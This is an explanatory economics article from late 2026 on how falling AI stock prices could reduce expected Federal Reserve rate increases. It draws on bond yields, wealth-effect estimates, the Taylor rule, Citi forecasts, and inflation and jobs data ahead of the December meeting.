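A fall in AI stocks can itself lower interest rates, because a weaker AI industry means less spending and less inflation, which gives the Fed less reason to raise rates. In the week to 20 November, investors reduced the number of rate increases they expected in 2027, but their expectations for December hardly changed. Some of that shift reversed when stocks recovered.

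### From share prices to inflation

When investors expect AI to make the economy more productive, they bid up shares, and companies invest more, long before any extra output arrives. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) gave two examples in May: a data-center project that competes for air-conditioning contractors, and an investor who buys a boat with gains on Nvidia stock. Both add to demand immediately. The Fed raised rates in 1999, when shares were also soaring and investment was heavy.

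Falling share prices reduce spending. Data-center builders find it harder to raise money, so they order less equipment and hire fewer contractors. Shareholders feel poorer and postpone large purchases. Businesses that lose those sales have less reason to hire and less room to raise prices. If inflation slows, the Fed can stop raising rates sooner.

All this takes time, because builders usually finish a site once they are halfway through it, and households adjust their spending over many months. But bond yields can respond within minutes because they depend on what investors expect the Fed to do later.

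### Why the December odds stayed near 92%

The 2-year Treasury yield fell from 4.88% to 4.63% in the week to 20 November, with just over half of the drop on Friday. The 10-year yield fell from 5.15% to 4.92%. Yet *This Stock Market Selloff Could Block the Fed's Rate Hikes* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that FedWatch still showed about a 92% chance of a quarter-point increase in December.

The two figures are compatible because the 2-year yield depends on all the Fed's decisions over two years, and December's is only one of them. The table shows how much various changes in expectations would lower the yield, ignoring any change in the term premium.

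| Change in what investors expect | Fall in the 2-year yield |
|---|---|
| December odds slip from 95% to 92% | less than 1 basis point |
| No December increase, and none later to replace it | about 24 |
| One fewer increase, in January 2027 | about 23 |
| One fewer increase, in June 2027 | about 18 |
| Two extra quarter-point cuts in November 2027 | 25 |

The yield fell by 25 basis points. Losing the expected December increase would explain nearly all of that, but the odds of a December increase would then have collapsed, and they didn't. Investors must instead have stopped expecting a little more than one later increase, or started expecting some cuts. We can't tell which from the yield alone.

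Investors still expected rates to rise. Assuming no term premium, a yield of 4.88% is consistent with between four and five quarter-point increases by the middle of 2027, and a yield of 4.63% with slightly more than three. Demand for safe bonds probably caused some of the fall in the yield, so expectations of Fed policy probably changed by less than the difference between these estimates.

### Boockvar's case for stopping after December

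On the morning of 20 November, Peter Boockvar, chief investment officer of OnePoint BFG Wealth Partners, argued for fewer rate increases. If the sell-off and the worries about AI spending continued, he didn't see how the Fed could raise rates again after December, "if they even do then". He thought some of Warsh's colleagues were "not reading the room". Metals, oil and fuel had also become cheaper, which lowers inflation directly.

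His case depends on how much of the economy is tied to AI. He estimated that data-center spending accounts for about half of US economic growth, and that AI makes up about half of the S&P 500's market value and 75% of its earnings growth.

The hyperscalers' accounts allow a rough check on the growth figure. Capital expenditure at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta rose by about $38 billion between the second and third quarters. The US economy produces roughly $7.7 trillion a quarter, so the increase was worth 0.5% of output, or 2 percentage points at an annual rate. The economy grew at a 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter, so Boockvar's estimate of "half" looks about right.

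But that is before subtracting imports. Chips made in Taiwan and data centers built in Europe add little to US output, and if half of the extra money went abroad, AI's share of growth would be closer to a quarter. Including spending by Oracle, CoreWeave and others would raise it again. The comparison also adjusts growth for inflation but not spending.

Other estimates vary widely. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that, without data centers and other information-processing technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1% in the first half of 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. That implies a share of growth far above half, though for a period more than a year earlier. It would also exaggerate the investment's importance if the calculation left out the investment but not the imports it required. Warsh, when he was the nominee for Fed chairman, thought AI investment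 would raise demand by only "a few tenths of a percent", according to the financial news service Newsquawk. He said it could have a much larger effect on what the economy can supply, but that the Fed couldn't count on this. If he was right, a slump in AI investment would do little to reduce inflation in the short run and could slow productivity growth later.

Boockvar's figure for the stock market is harder to test because it depends on what counts as AI. Amazon and Microsoft would account for a large part of any such total, but both have big businesses that predate the AI boom.

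The hyperscalers' spending plans also complicated the growth argument, regardless of share prices. Investment adds to growth only when it increases, and the companies' own forecasts implied that they would spend about the same in the fourth quarter as in the third. Their direct contribution to growth could therefore drop to around zero even while their spending stayed at a record.

### A rough estimate of lost household spending

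The wealth effect is the change in spending that follows a change in wealth. According to Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, a standard estimate is that consumer spending changes by about two cents for each dollar of stock-market wealth gained or lost. He calculated that a $10 trillion loss on stocks would reduce spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of US output. He thinks this would slow growth substantially but probably not push a healthy economy into recession.

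The same two cents can give a figure for autumn 2026, based on the fall in the value of the S&P 500.

| Date | Loss since the 6 October record | Lost spending | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Nov | $6.8–8.7 trillion | $136–174 billion | 0.4–0.6% |
| 2 Dec | $3.1–4.0 trillion | $62–80 billion | 0.2–0.3% |

These amounts are probably too high. Foreigners own some US shares, and their losses don't affect American shops. The record high was also brief, and a household that hadn't yet spent its summer gains has little to cut back when it loses them.

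The economist John Taylor's 1993 rule of thumb lowers the policy rate by half a percentage point for every 1% that output falls relative to its normal level, and raises it by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation. By that rule, the lost spending at the low of 20 November would justify a policy rate about a quarter of a point lower, the size of one ordinary increase. Bond investors lowered their expectations for the policy rate by about as much that week, although they were presumably thinking about data-center investment too.

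By 2 December, the remaining stock losses lowered the policy rate implied by the rule by only about 0.1 percentage points. Inflation has a much stronger effect in the rule. If inflation turned out just a tenth of a point higher than expected, the implied rate would rise by 0.15 points, enough to offset the effect of the remaining losses.

### Citi's changing forecast

Like Boockvar, Citi linked AI stocks to the Fed. In a note on 20 November, it said markets were signaling that rates were unsustainably high, as share valuations fell and the risk of slower AI investment grew. It still expected the Fed to raise rates by a quarter point in December to protect its credibility on inflation.

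In early September, Citi expected no rate change in 2026 and three cuts in 2027. Its economist Andrew Hollenhorst wrote that the cuts could come sooner if enthusiasm for AI cooled and stocks fell, according to Yicai's *花旗推迟美联储降息预期，目前预计 2027 年将降息三次* (2026). The Fed raised rates less than two weeks later. In mid-October, Citi added a December increase to its forecast, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Citigroup now expects a Fed rate hike in December 2026* (2026). By 2 December it had added another for January 2027, having previously expected no increases that year, according to EconoTimes' *Citigroup Adds a January 2027 Fed Hike to Its Rate Outlook* (2026).

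AI stocks fell, as Hollenhorst had imagined, but Citi ended up forecasting more rate increases because inflation had risen more than he expected.

Citi's stock strategist, Scott Chronert, forecast that the S&P 500 would end 2027 at 8,300, about 12% above its level on 2 December. EconoTimes' *Citigroup Sets 8,300 S&P 500 Target for 2027 on Policy Timing* (2026) reported that his forecast assumed the pressure from Fed policy would peak in the first quarter and ease in the second half of the year.

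### How the Fed has responded to falling stocks

Many investors believe the Fed will cut rates whenever asset prices fall far enough. They call this the "Fed put", after an option that limits its owner's losses. Fed officials dislike the idea, but Irwin (2026), in *What a wobbling stock market means for Fed rate hikes*, counted four times this century when market turbulence preceded a turn toward easier policy: 2001, 2007, 2016 and 2019.

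The most thorough study of the question is *The Economics of the Fed Put* (2021) by Anna Cieslak and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen. They found that since the mid-1990s, falls in the stock market have coincided with lower Fed growth forecasts and have predicted easier policy. Their analysis of the Fed's minutes and transcripts showed that officials worried mainly that shareholders would spend less as their wealth fell. To a lesser extent, officials treated falling shares as a warning about the economy. They found little evidence that the Fed had overreacted.

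This supports Boockvar's reasoning, since the officials in those records worried about the same loss of spending. But inflation was low for most of the period studied. Irwin noted that inflation was persistently below 2% in the 2010s, so the Fed lost little by dropping planned rate increases. In 2026 inflation had exceeded the target for nearly six years and was rising again.

A pause might not help AI companies much. In *Warning*, the economist Paul Krugman argued that interest rates have little effect on investment in equipment that soon becomes obsolete, which describes AI chips well. The Fed could still support house building and other spending, but it couldn't make a data center profitable if customers didn't want to rent it.

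Steven Wieting and David Bailin of the investment firm CIO Group thought the greater danger was that the Fed would tighten too late. In *A Violent Adjustment to a Reactive, Pro-Cyclical Fed* (2026), they argued that the Fed had cut rates while AI spending boomed and was now raising them near the end of the boom. Rates had peaked at a similar point in May 2000, after the internet boom, and in June 2006, near the top of the housing boom. Wieting and Bailin accepted that policy was less out of line this time. With inflation at 3.8% in October, the real policy rate was barely above zero.

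### Inflation and jobs data before the December meeting

The inflation figures of 25 November strengthened the case for raising rates despite the fall in stocks. The Fed's preferred price index rose 3.8% in the year to October, up from 3.6% in September, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). Excluding food and energy, it rose 3.3%, which was 0.1 percentage points more than economists had forecast. Under the Taylor rule, that difference alone would justify a slightly higher policy rate.

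On the same day, the government raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. But in October, consumer spending fell very slightly after inflation, even though incomes rose 0.7%, helped by a one-time Medicare rebate. One nearly flat month of spending is far too little to identify a wealth effect from the fall in AI stocks, which also began in October.

Wieting and Bailin thought much of the inflation was a temporary effect of energy costs. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, disagreed, telling Xinhua that the problem was "bigger than an energy shock". The rise in prices outside food and energy supports her view, although expensive fuel also raises the cost of making and delivering other goods.

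After these releases, investors again expected another increase in January. The 10-year yield reached 5.08% on 2 December, regaining about 70% of its fall in the week to 20 November. Stocks had recovered too, but higher oil prices and strong data also pushed yields up, so the recovery in stocks may not have caused the rise.

The jobs data then complicated matters:

| Date | Figure | Result | Forecast |
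|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Dec | Private jobs in November, from the payroll company ADP | +76,000 | +75,000 |
| 4 Dec | All jobs in November, from the Labor Department | −6,000 | +90,000 |
| 4 Dec | Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The Labor Department also removed 78,000 jobs from its counts for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). That undid most of the 84,000 it had added to earlier months in its previous report. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggested that high interest rates and inflation might be making employers more cautious.

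Unemployment can fall while jobs disappear because the two figures come from separate surveys, one of households and one of employers. The household survey counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work or waiting to return to a job, and in November a smaller share of people were working or looking. Economists told Global News (*U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike*, 2026) that the report was confusing and hard to reconcile with other labor data. ADP's figure is one example of such data, though it leaves out government workers.

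The jobs report pointed to a similar path for interest rates as the bond market had on 20 November. An increase in December remained likely, but weak hiring and wages made rapid further increases in 2027 harder to justify, according to MarketPulse's *US payrolls fall by 6,000 in November*. Daly's *Weak Jobs Report Unlikely to Derail Fed Rate Hike* (2026) also found that experts still expected the Fed to raise rates, because inflation was high and unemployment had fallen.

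This did not obviously help AI stocks. According to Dow Jones (2026), they fell on 4 December after signs of slower growth at OpenAI, and the losses erased Wall Street's gain for the week. If the decline continued, Boockvar's condition for stopping after December would apply again. Tim Duy, chief US economist at SGH Macro Advisors, had set a stricter condition before the jobs report, telling clients that if inflation stayed above target, markets would have to fall "considerably" further to prevent increases in January and March.

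On 2 December, futures prices implied a 90.9% chance of a quarter-point increase at the meeting of 8 and 9 December. Investors largely considered that decision settled, and the asset manager Impax thought the officials' new forecasts would matter more, EconoTimes reported. The officials' median forecast in September implied no increases in 2027, while investors and Citi now expected one in January.
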